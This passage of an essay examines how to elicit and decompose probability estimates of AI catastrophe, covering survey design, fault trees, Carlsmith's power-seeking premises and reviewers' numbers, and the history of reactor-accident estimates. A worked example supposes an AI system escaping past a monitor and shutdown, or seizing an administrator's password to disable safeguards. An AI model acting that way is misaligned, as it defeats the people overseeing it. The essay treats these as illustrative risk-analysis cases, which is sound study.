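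*Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) reviews decades of research on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. It found almost no data on events with a probability below 10%, so this research offers limited help with estimates of AI catastrophe. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) says that people usually ignore small probabilities but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. If that is right, asking about extinction raises the estimate, whatever the format of the question.

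### A procedure for asking

Asking for percentages tends to raise answers, and giving examples of rare events tends to lower them, so researchers who use only one format can't tell how much it affected the results. The following steps take each participant perhaps half an hour more.

1. Start with comparisons. Ask whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than extinction by nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid, and roughly how many times. Morris proposes something similar, asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. The graduates' answers suggest that comparisons survive a change of format much better than absolute numbers do. Their medians fell by nearly six orders, while AI's share of the total only went from 40% to 50%. This is weak evidence, because a ratio of two medians may not match anybody's own ratio, and people who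 choose the lowest example every time will make all risks look equal.

2. Ask for the probability in both formats, with a free choice of decimals and no menu. A random half of the participants should begin with percentages and the other half with "1 in X", ideally with other questions in between. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggests asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for example) and narrowing it down afterwards. That makes people decide how many zeros they mean.

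3. If the survey shows examples, vary them. One random group could see a list that stops at 1 in 1,000 and another a list that continues to 1 in 10 million. If the second group's answers are much lower, the difference is an estimate of the anchoring effect.

4. Add rare events of known frequency as test questions, and keep them off the list of examples. Karger suggests deaths from lightning or falling fridges, because researchers know roughly what the answers are and can see which format produces better ones. By the time of the interview, an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov had found differences in accuracy between formats, though with only a few hundred people so far. The questions need a stated period. Likelier's *Lightning strike* cites the US National Weather Service for an average of 27 lightning deaths a year from 2009 to 2018, which is about 1 in 12 million per American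 per year but about 1 in 150,000 over an 80-year life. Someone who has the wrong period in mind will be off by almost two orders even if they know the statistics perfectly. Success on these questions is also limited evidence about AI, since a person can know how often lightning kills and still be wrong about something that has never happened.

5. Show each person both of their answers and ask which they stand by. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a statistic in several formats, and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures that have different denominators. So the two answers should appear over the same one. For the graduates' medians, that would be 20 million in a billion and 33 in a billion. Few people could look at those two figures and believe that they had meant both. Someone who can't choose between them should be able to say so, and the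 analyst should then record the whole range, because an average of the two would be a number the person never held.

6. Separate zero from "too small to say". The questionnaire in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined 0% as certainty that something is not the case or will never occur. A definition like that helps, but it leaves no place for a person who thinks extinction is possible and can't tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. Better to offer "impossible", "possible, but too unlikely for me to give a number" and "I don't know" as three separate boxes. Whoever ticks the second could still give an upper limit, such as "below one in a million", which would be enough for many decisions and would spare the analyst from having to invent a tiny number in place of a zero.

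## Breaking the catastrophe into steps

A single probability of extinction by AI doesn't show which part of the story a person doubts. Risk analysts therefore split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each, and calculate the total. This method, called decomposition, is good for locating disagreements, but it can also turn modest differences over the steps into very large differences in the total. Some critics also think it makes estimates of AI risk too low.

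### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from one event and follows what may happen next. It branches at each junction, and the probabilities of the branches add up to 100%. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a small tree with four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the period.
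- p₂ is the chance that it takes over the important decisions, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over.
- p₄ is the chance that it can't correct its goals when they later go wrong, if they were sound at first.

Two branches end in doom, so the total is:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every probability is 50%, the first branch has a chance of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, which makes 19% in all.

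Multiplying the probabilities along each branch follows the AND rule. The chance that A, B and C all happen is P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B). Each probability must be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

The OR rule gives the probability of an event that can happen in several ways. Growiec and Prettner can add the probabilities of their two branches because only one branch can occur. When two routes could both occur, adding their probabilities would double-count the cases where both do. If the routes are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each one does not occur and subtracts the result from 1. Routes with probabilities of 10% and 20% give a combined probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

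A fault tree works in the other direction, from a failure back to its causes, and joins the causes with AND and OR gates. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, trace the method to safety engineering and note that researchers have since applied it to nuclear war and AI. In a small example with invented numbers, a company loses control of an AI system if somebody steals it (2%), or if the system tries to escape (10%) and a monitor misses the attempt (20%) and the emergency shutdown fails (30%).

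- The AND gate gives 10% × 20% × 30% = 0.6% for escape.
- The OR gate gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.994 = 2.6% for theft or escape.

A monitor twice as good would only lower the total to 2.3%, because most of the risk comes from theft.

### One cause behind several failures

The 0.6% is correct only if 30% is the chance that the shutdown fails when the monitor has already failed. If the same problem tends to make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the figure should be higher.

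If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But suppose a single cause, such as the AI system obtaining an administrator's password, disables all three in 1% of cases, while each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall. All three then fail together in 1.07% of cases, almost eleven times as often. Adding more safeguards that the same cause can disable hardly helps. With ten of them, the calculation that assumes independence gives one in ten billion, but the common cause keeps the true figure at about 1%. Two analysts could therefore agree on how often each safeguard fails and still differ by eight orders of magnitude, because only one of them considered a common cause.

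In 2015, scientists' estimates of the chance that influenza research would accidentally start a pandemic differed by nearly as much. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier calculated the risk for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He started from a historical infection rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year, and a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He then multiplied by six factors for the laboratory's precautions and the virus's weaker spread (0.1, 0.35, 0.2, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5), which together divided the risk by almost three million. He concluded that in a laboratory with ten workers, an infection would spread further less than once in 33 billion years.

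His opponents had estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year, according to a summary quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*. Beard and colleagues say the two sides' estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, even though both sides used the same simple model.

*Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) called the factor of 0.1 arbitrary and said that no data supported the 0.01 for quarantine. It also objected that many workers in the historical infection data had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was counting those protections twice. Its most damaging objection was that a single mistake can bypass every precaution in a laboratory. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, dangerous material had left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly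 believed it was safe, and the precautions there could not protect anyone in the laboratory that received it.

Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees, can represent such dependencies. Beard and colleagues rate them above fault trees for that reason, but the analyst has to supply a probability for every conditional relationship, and for AI most of those probabilities would be guesses.

### How modest disagreements multiply

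People can also end up far apart without any mistake about common causes. Suppose that three people accept the same six steps, and each gives every step the same probability:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 20% | 0.0064% (about 1 in 16,000) |
| 1% | 1 in a trillion |

The first two differ only fourfold at each of the six steps, but their totals differ by a factor of 4,096, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. In general, if two people differ by a factor of r at each of n steps, their totals differ by a factor of rⁿ. A gap of ten orders of magnitude over six steps therefore needs a factor of 10^(10/6), or about 46, at each step, as when one person says 92% every time and another says 2%.

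Most people aren't so consistent. A forecaster may expect AI to arrive soon but think people can probably control it, and these two answers partly offset each other. Let σ be the standard deviation of a group's answers to each step, measured in orders of magnitude.

- If answers to different steps are unrelated, the standard deviation of the totals is σ × √n.
- If people who are high on one step are equally high on all the others, it is σ × n.

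With six steps and a σ of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) at each, the final estimates have a σ of 1.2 orders if people's disagreements are independent from step to step, and 3 orders if each person leans the same way at every step. A typical person is therefore within a factor of 17 of the centre in the first case and within a factor of 1,000 in the second. A general outlook on technology or human competence, applied at every step, spreads estimates much further than the same amount of random disagreement.

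Even random errors produce wide spreads. As titotal points out, multiplying many numbers with independent errors tends to give a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which can cover many orders of magnitude.

The square root also matters for one person's uncertainty. An analyst with a range for each step might multiply the low ends together, then the high ends, and report the two products as the range for the total. Beard and colleagues warn that this overstates the uncertainty, since the steps will rarely all come out at their extremes.

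### Carlsmith's six premises

The main worked example for AI is Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimates the probability that such systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives their running product.

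| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
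| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

People could survive an existential catastrophe, so the 5% isn't comparable with the XPT's figures for extinction.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. His total moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He got about 1% when he used low estimates for all the premises and about 40% when he used high ones, so one person's estimates spanned about 1.6 orders of magnitude.

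In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but certainty about the first premise would have raised the total only from 5.1% to 7.9%, and certainty about the first two only to 9.9%. Faster AI progress therefore can't explain the whole increase unless he also gave more weight to disasters outside the six premises. Modest increases in the first five premises, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would give 10.4%.

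### Where the reviewers part

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of the report to put their own numbers on its premises. Nine of the twelve published reviews gave a number for each of the six premises. The overall estimates are the reviewers' own and don't always equal the product of their six numbers.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
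|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
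| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Of the other three, Nate Soares merged several premises and estimated more than 77% overall, David Wallace gave no figure for the last premise but estimated 2% overall, and an anonymous computer scientist skipped one premise and estimated less than 0.001% overall.

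Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad are at opposite ends of the table. The probabilities they assign to the premises multiply to totals 6.3 orders of magnitude apart. They almost agree about whether the systems will be feasible, and both give 98% for the last premise. They differ 4.5-fold on incentives and threefold on major damage. Their 750-fold difference on the difficulty of alignment and 190-fold difference on disempowerment account for 82% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

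So anyone deciding between Thorstad and Kokotajlo can set aside when advanced AI will arrive and examine whether AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument that they would, and his paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the mathematical results that others have offered in support. He also doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and thought the world might never get a useful warning before a disaster.

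Without Thorstad, the remaining eight reviewers are much closer together, with premises that multiply out to between 0.4% and 44%, a range of about two orders of magnitude. The standard deviation of those eight totals is 0.7 orders of magnitude. It would be about 0.5 if each reviewer's answers to the six premises were unrelated, and 1.1 if the same people were always high or always low. So general outlook seems to play a part, but the reviewers were not simply optimists and pessimists. The anonymous engineer thought it likely that the systems would be feasible, that alignment would be difficult, and that disempowerment would follow, but still ended at 2%, mainly because they expected people to learn from early failures before AI did major damage.

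Wallace's low total is also misleading on its own, because he gave only a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070. If they did become feasible and people had strong incentives to build them, his other answers would imply a 21% chance of disempowerment, about twice Carlsmith's 10% under the same conditions. Wallace is therefore more worried than Carlsmith about what would happen once the technology exists, even though his total is lower.

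The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, who gave an overall figure of 1% in May 2023. That looks like a fivefold disagreement with Carlsmith, but the premises reveal a larger one:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 25% |
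| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as he was over the first three premises and about 50 times as optimistic over the last three. They accepted most of the technical concerns but doubted that the result would be catastrophic.

Their six figures multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of their overall answer. Part of the gap may come from combining people's answers one step at a time, since Beard and colleagues note that a group's typical answers to the steps can give a very different total from its typical answer to the whole question. The gap may also be a sign that multiplying steps produces totals lower than the probabilities people actually believe.

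### Whether long chains push the answer down

Just before the first Republican debate in 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the party's presidential nomination, which Trump later won. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 1.6% (0.5⁶).

By March 2016 Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* grants that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was to assume that Trump would still have only even odds at each remaining stage after surviving the first four.

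A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose one in ten outsider candidates is strong and has a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the rest are weak and have a 45% chance. Nobody can tell them apart at the start.

- An average outsider has a 49.5% chance at the first stage. Using that figure six times gives 1.5%.
- The correct chance of passing all six is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 6.1%, four times as high.
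- After four stages, 64% of the survivors are strong candidates, and the chance of passing both remaining stages is 59%.

Each success is evidence that the candidate is strong, so the probabilities of later successes should rise. The candidate's hidden strength is a common cause of the successes, and the failures that lead to an AI catastrophe could have a common cause too. A world in which alignment turns out to be hard may also be one in which companies are careless and governments are slow, which would make the later failures more likely.

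The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably pictured the later contests using his existing beliefs about Trump, without imagining how earlier victories would change those beliefs. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises avoiding this style of reasoning altogether.

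Carlsmith acknowledges that a chain of premises like his could mislead in three ways. When people judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. And the conclusion could be true even if some premise is false.

If a cautious person never gives any step more than a 90% probability, their overall estimate can't exceed 66% with four steps, 53% with six or 28% with twelve. The number of steps is partly the writer's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents much the same argument as four claims about capable systems, misaligned goals, power-seeking and disempowerment.

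To check his result, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again makes about 5%. He also reworded the premises to describe things going well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This agreement suggests his estimates are consistent, but it is weak evidence against bias, because he said he had grown used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make his probabilities match. A better test would randomly give new participants a version with three, six or twelve premises and compare the totals.

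Kokotajlo, who raised the fallacy in his review, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Such a difference could reflect a correction for bias or the risk from routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover. Survey designers should therefore ask for an overall estimate as well as a probability for each step, and ask anyone whose answers don't match to explain why.

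There is also a good case for using chains. The AND rule is a theorem, so a chain with correct conditional probabilities gives the right answer. Events that need many things to go right are less likely, and titotal adds that a forecaster who ignored the length of a presidential campaign would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who faded after a spell of popularity. A bias in chains doesn't show that other methods are better, and Carlsmith points out that an argument with few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen.

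### When survival needs every step

A single chain leaves out every other route to the same result. Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because people might deploy a system that looks unattractive, or build one out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His argument also excludes people using AI to seize power themselves. In an experiment with fault trees, people barely noticed missing branches, so reviewers may be poor at spotting what a chain omits.

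*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many routes to disaster can make the total probability too high. Ten independent routes at a modest-sounding 5% each give a total of about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been under 10%. Someone who avoids probabilities near 0 or 1 will get too low an answer from a long chain of steps and too high an answer from a long list of alternatives.

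Soares's deeper objection was that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Eli Lifland similarly objected that the report is framed around how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. Growiec and Prettner express part of this view when they write that there is one way to give AI the right goals and many ways to fail.

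The choice of tree can reverse the conclusion. The second column below lists six steps that must all happen for humanity to be doomed, while the third lists six different steps that must all happen for it to survive.

| Probability of each step | Chance of doom if doom needs all six | Chance of doom if survival needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

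A perfectly consistent person would get the same chance of doom from either tree, because they would give the steps different probabilities in each. But someone who has little idea and answers 50% at every step will get odds of doom of 1 to 63 from one tree and 63 to 1 from the other, a difference of 3.6 orders of magnitude.

Carlsmith's positively worded version doesn't test this, because it has the same structure as the original. It replaces each original premise with its opposite, and any one of those opposites is enough to save humanity.

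Which tree fits better depends on whether one success is enough to prevent catastrophe. If any one precaution, such as a working shutdown switch, could save humanity after all the others had failed, catastrophe requires every precaution to fail. If humanity must solve alignment, stop careless developers, and keep AI systems aligned as they change, failing at any one of these is enough for catastrophe. The real situation probably mixes the two, and a fault tree can show both kinds of gate. Before asking for any numbers, researchers could ask survey respondents to name anything that would prevent catastrophe by itself. People who can name several such things are picturing a different tree from people who can name none, and their answers to a shared list of premises will not reveal that difference.

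### When decomposition narrows a gap

Breaking the catastrophe into steps can narrow a gap between estimates when much of it comes from a step that evidence can settle. Leopold Aschenbrenner's premises give a total probability one tenth of Carlsmith's, largely because he put the chance that the relevant AI systems would be feasible by 2070 at 25%, while Carlsmith put it at 65%. If such systems became feasible and nothing else changed, their totals would be 2.1% and 7.9%, less than a factor of four apart. Forecasts have already moved toward earlier dates. Growiec and Prettner cite a median forecast of 2032 for the arrival of transformative AI on the prediction website Metaculus, as of April 2026.

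The same news would barely narrow the gap between Kokotajlo and Thorstad. Decomposition moved their dispute from the end of humanity to the difficulty of alignment and the chance of disempowerment, where they still differ by factors of 750 and 190. Splitting those steps again would help only if it led to something people can observe, such as how often AI systems try to gain power in realistic tests. Otherwise an equally large disagreement would reappear in the smaller steps, and it could grow, because two people with opposite outlooks may differ at each new step and those differences multiply.

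## How reactor-accident estimates were contested and tested

Nuclear engineers, much like forecasters of AI catastrophe, tried to estimate the probability of an accident that nobody had seen. They split the accident into steps, calculated a small probability for it, and argued about the result for years. Unlike AI forecasters, they could later check their estimate against operating experience. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), and three accidents have badly damaged reactor cores.

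The best-known calculation, from 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The accident record since then suggests a rate about three times as high, though luck could explain the difference. Some estimates made before 1975 were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Estimates before 1975

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published WASH-740, a report on the worst accident it could imagine at a large reactor. The report estimated that such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Its probabilities were guesses, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor-year. Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC had polled experts and settled on around one in a million, but admitted that "no one knows now or will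 ever know" the exact value.

An update in the mid-1960s produced an even wider spread. According to Wellock, one contractor looked at the short operating record and concluded that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) per reactor-year. The two are between five and 13 orders of magnitude apart. The first is an upper limit, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A few hundred accident-free years can't show that the yearly risk is much below one in a few hundred. AEC staff thought the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

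Estimates of the chance that emergency shutdown would fail differed almost as widely. When something goes wrong in a reactor, control rods are supposed to stop the chain reaction. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance of an accident in which the rods failed to stop the reaction at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff put the chance that a shutdown system would fail at one in 1,000. The two figures differ by 11.6 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the full range of the superforecasters' estimates for extinction by AI.

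A number like one in 400 trillion is hard to reach without assuming that backup systems fail independently. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, allowed for a fire or a manufacturing defect that could disable all the backups at once, and estimated about one failure in 1,000 attempts. By then, a shared defect had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

### How Rasmussen's team reached one in 20,000

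In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk properly. About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published it that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

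The team used event trees that started from failures such as a broken cooling pipe, and fault trees that traced the failure of each safety system back to individual pumps, valves and human errors. They screened thousands of paths, kept those that contributed most of the risk, and added up their probabilities.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes where the failure rates came from. Rasmussen's team used reactor records where it could, but these were too short for many rare faults, so it borrowed data from similar equipment outside the nuclear industry. Where that ran out too, it relied on engineers' judgement. The experts guessed the probabilities of single steps rather than of a core melt as a whole, and most of these guesses came from people who had experience of that kind of event.

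The total estimated chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year.

Most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, according to the study. To estimate deaths, the team used 140,000 combinations of radioactive release size, weather and nearby population. It concluded that the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was one in 100 million per reactor-year, 5,000 times lower than the chance of a melt. For 100 reactors, this gives one in a million per year. According to the executive summary, a meteor was equally likely to hit a US population centre and kill 1,000 people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later cancers.

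Wellock's account of the study's origins gives reasons to suspect bias. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would bury WASH-740, and Commissioner James Ramey joked that he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. Rasmussen had done little of the fault-tree work when he won the commissioners' approval in May 1973 with a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences.

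The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000. Wellock writes that the result surprised even Rasmussen and ended the regulators' habit of assuming one in a million. The two figures describe different events, so the difference isn't simply a 60-fold increase in risk. The sponsors seem to have influenced the presentation more than the calculation. Ramey had added the comparison with everyday risks, which became the executive summary.

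### What the Lewis review found

In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the director of regulation, wrote to Rasmussen that his staff were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. Outside critics were much harsher, and after complaints from Congress the NRC appointed a panel of seven, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and past defenders of the study.

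In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues endorsed the method but criticised much of how Rasmussen's team had used it. They could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of five.

Their most striking example was the calculated chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. The chance of one rod failing was about one in 10,000.

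- If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².
- If the failure of one rod brings down the others 1% of the time, the probability is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.
- Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper limits and took their geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average of the two limits would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times as high. Nothing about reactors makes one average more correct than the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They thought it better to report limits than a single number when so little was known.

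They also preferred a later estimate based on experience. Inspectors had found one shutdown system out of order in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault would stay hidden for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order at a given moment is about 1/659 × 1/26, or one in 17,000. That was only four or five times WASH-1400's figure for the whole shutdown system, so the strange averaging distorted the result less than it might have. By the same estimate, General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion would be too low by about ten orders of magnitude.

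Understating the uncertainty can also make the expected number of accidents too low. WASH-1400 gave medians and usually assumed a lognormal distribution. The mean of such a distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If a factor of five in either direction covers 90% of the possibilities, σ is 0.98 and the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the right factor were 30, σ would be 2.07 and the mean would be 8.5 times the median, or about one in 2,400 per reactor-year. The factor of 30 is only an illustration, because Lewis and colleagues did not have time to work out a replacement for five.

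Another problem was that the team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shut-off that many other reactors lacked, and it cut the calculated chance of a meltdown in one type of accident by a factor of ten.

### The candle at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and the final report, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a review of Wellock's book *Safe Enough?*, one of them held the flame too close to some foam rubber and set it on fire. The fire spread along electrical cables and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves and their only source of cooling water was a pump meant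 for something else, but they repaired the valves in time.

WASH-1400 had not treated fire as an important cause of accidents. In an appendix to the final report, Rasmussen's team estimated that the Browns Ferry fire had a one-in-300 chance of melting the core. Lewis and colleagues objected to the method. The last four valves had failed after five and a half hours, so the team assumed that such valves fail at random with that average lifetime, which implied a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But the valves had failed because they all drew compressed air from the same tank, which ran out. The reviewers pointed out that, by the team's reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

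The fire also showed that a plant may differ from its design. The builders had broken rules on separating the cables of backup systems, and a fault tree based on the design would not have included that violation.

The way the trees handled human actions could make the estimate too low or too high. A worker's mistake started the fire, and Lewis and colleagues suspected that the trees left out some accidents caused by human error. But the operators saved the reactor by improvising, and the trees included little of that kind of improvisation. The reviewers saw no easy way to balance the two effects.

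Science Applications, Inc. was one of the contractors on WASH-1400. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So analysts who disagreed about whether the study's estimate was too high or too low agreed that it had overstated its precision. Lewis suggested in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that Rasmussen agreed as well.

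Critics still make some of the complaints they made about the study. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that reactor risk assessments assume that ageing causes no damage, that pressure vessels never fail, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than they do in practice.

### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

The NRC had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" in 1975, but it accepted the review's findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress with letters dated 18 January 1979, the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still wanted its staff to use the study's method more widely, especially for comparing one accident path with another.

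Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

Rasmussen's team had identified this type of accident, though it had not predicted this exact one. Engineers had mostly worried about a large pipe breaking or the reactor vessel bursting, whereas WASH-1400 attributed much of the risk to small leaks, minor disturbances and human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect this. WASH-1400's breakdown of the risk by cause therefore contained a useful warning, even though nobody could vouch for the total risk estimate.

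The accident was also some evidence that the study's total for the chance of a melt was too low. US commercial reactors had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2.5%. At one in 4,000, the upper end of the study's range, it was about 12%. One accident couldn't settle much, so critics and defenders both had to wait for more evidence.

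### Predicted and observed core damage

Two more accidents followed. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. That makes three accidents and five damaged cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide.

If accidents occur independently at a constant rate and the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k accidents is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. At a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, λ is 1. The chances of zero, one and two accidents are 37%, 37% and 18%, and the chance of three or more is 8%. The table repeats this calculation for other rates.

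| Core-damage rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 (WASH-1400, upper end) | 5 | 88% |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (WASH-1400, lower end) | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | about 1 in 760,000 |

The observed rate is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, three times WASH-1400's figure of one per 20,000. But three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 32,000 reactor-years to one per 2,300, which includes WASH-1400's figure. A rate of one per million is very hard to reconcile with the record.

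Counting damaged cores instead of accidents gives a rate of one in 4,000, but the formula no longer applies because one tsunami damaged three of the five cores. Partial melting also occurred at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including those accidents would double the total to six and the rate to one in 3,300. Analysts have to decide how much damage counts and which reactors to include, just as forecasters have to define an AI catastrophe.

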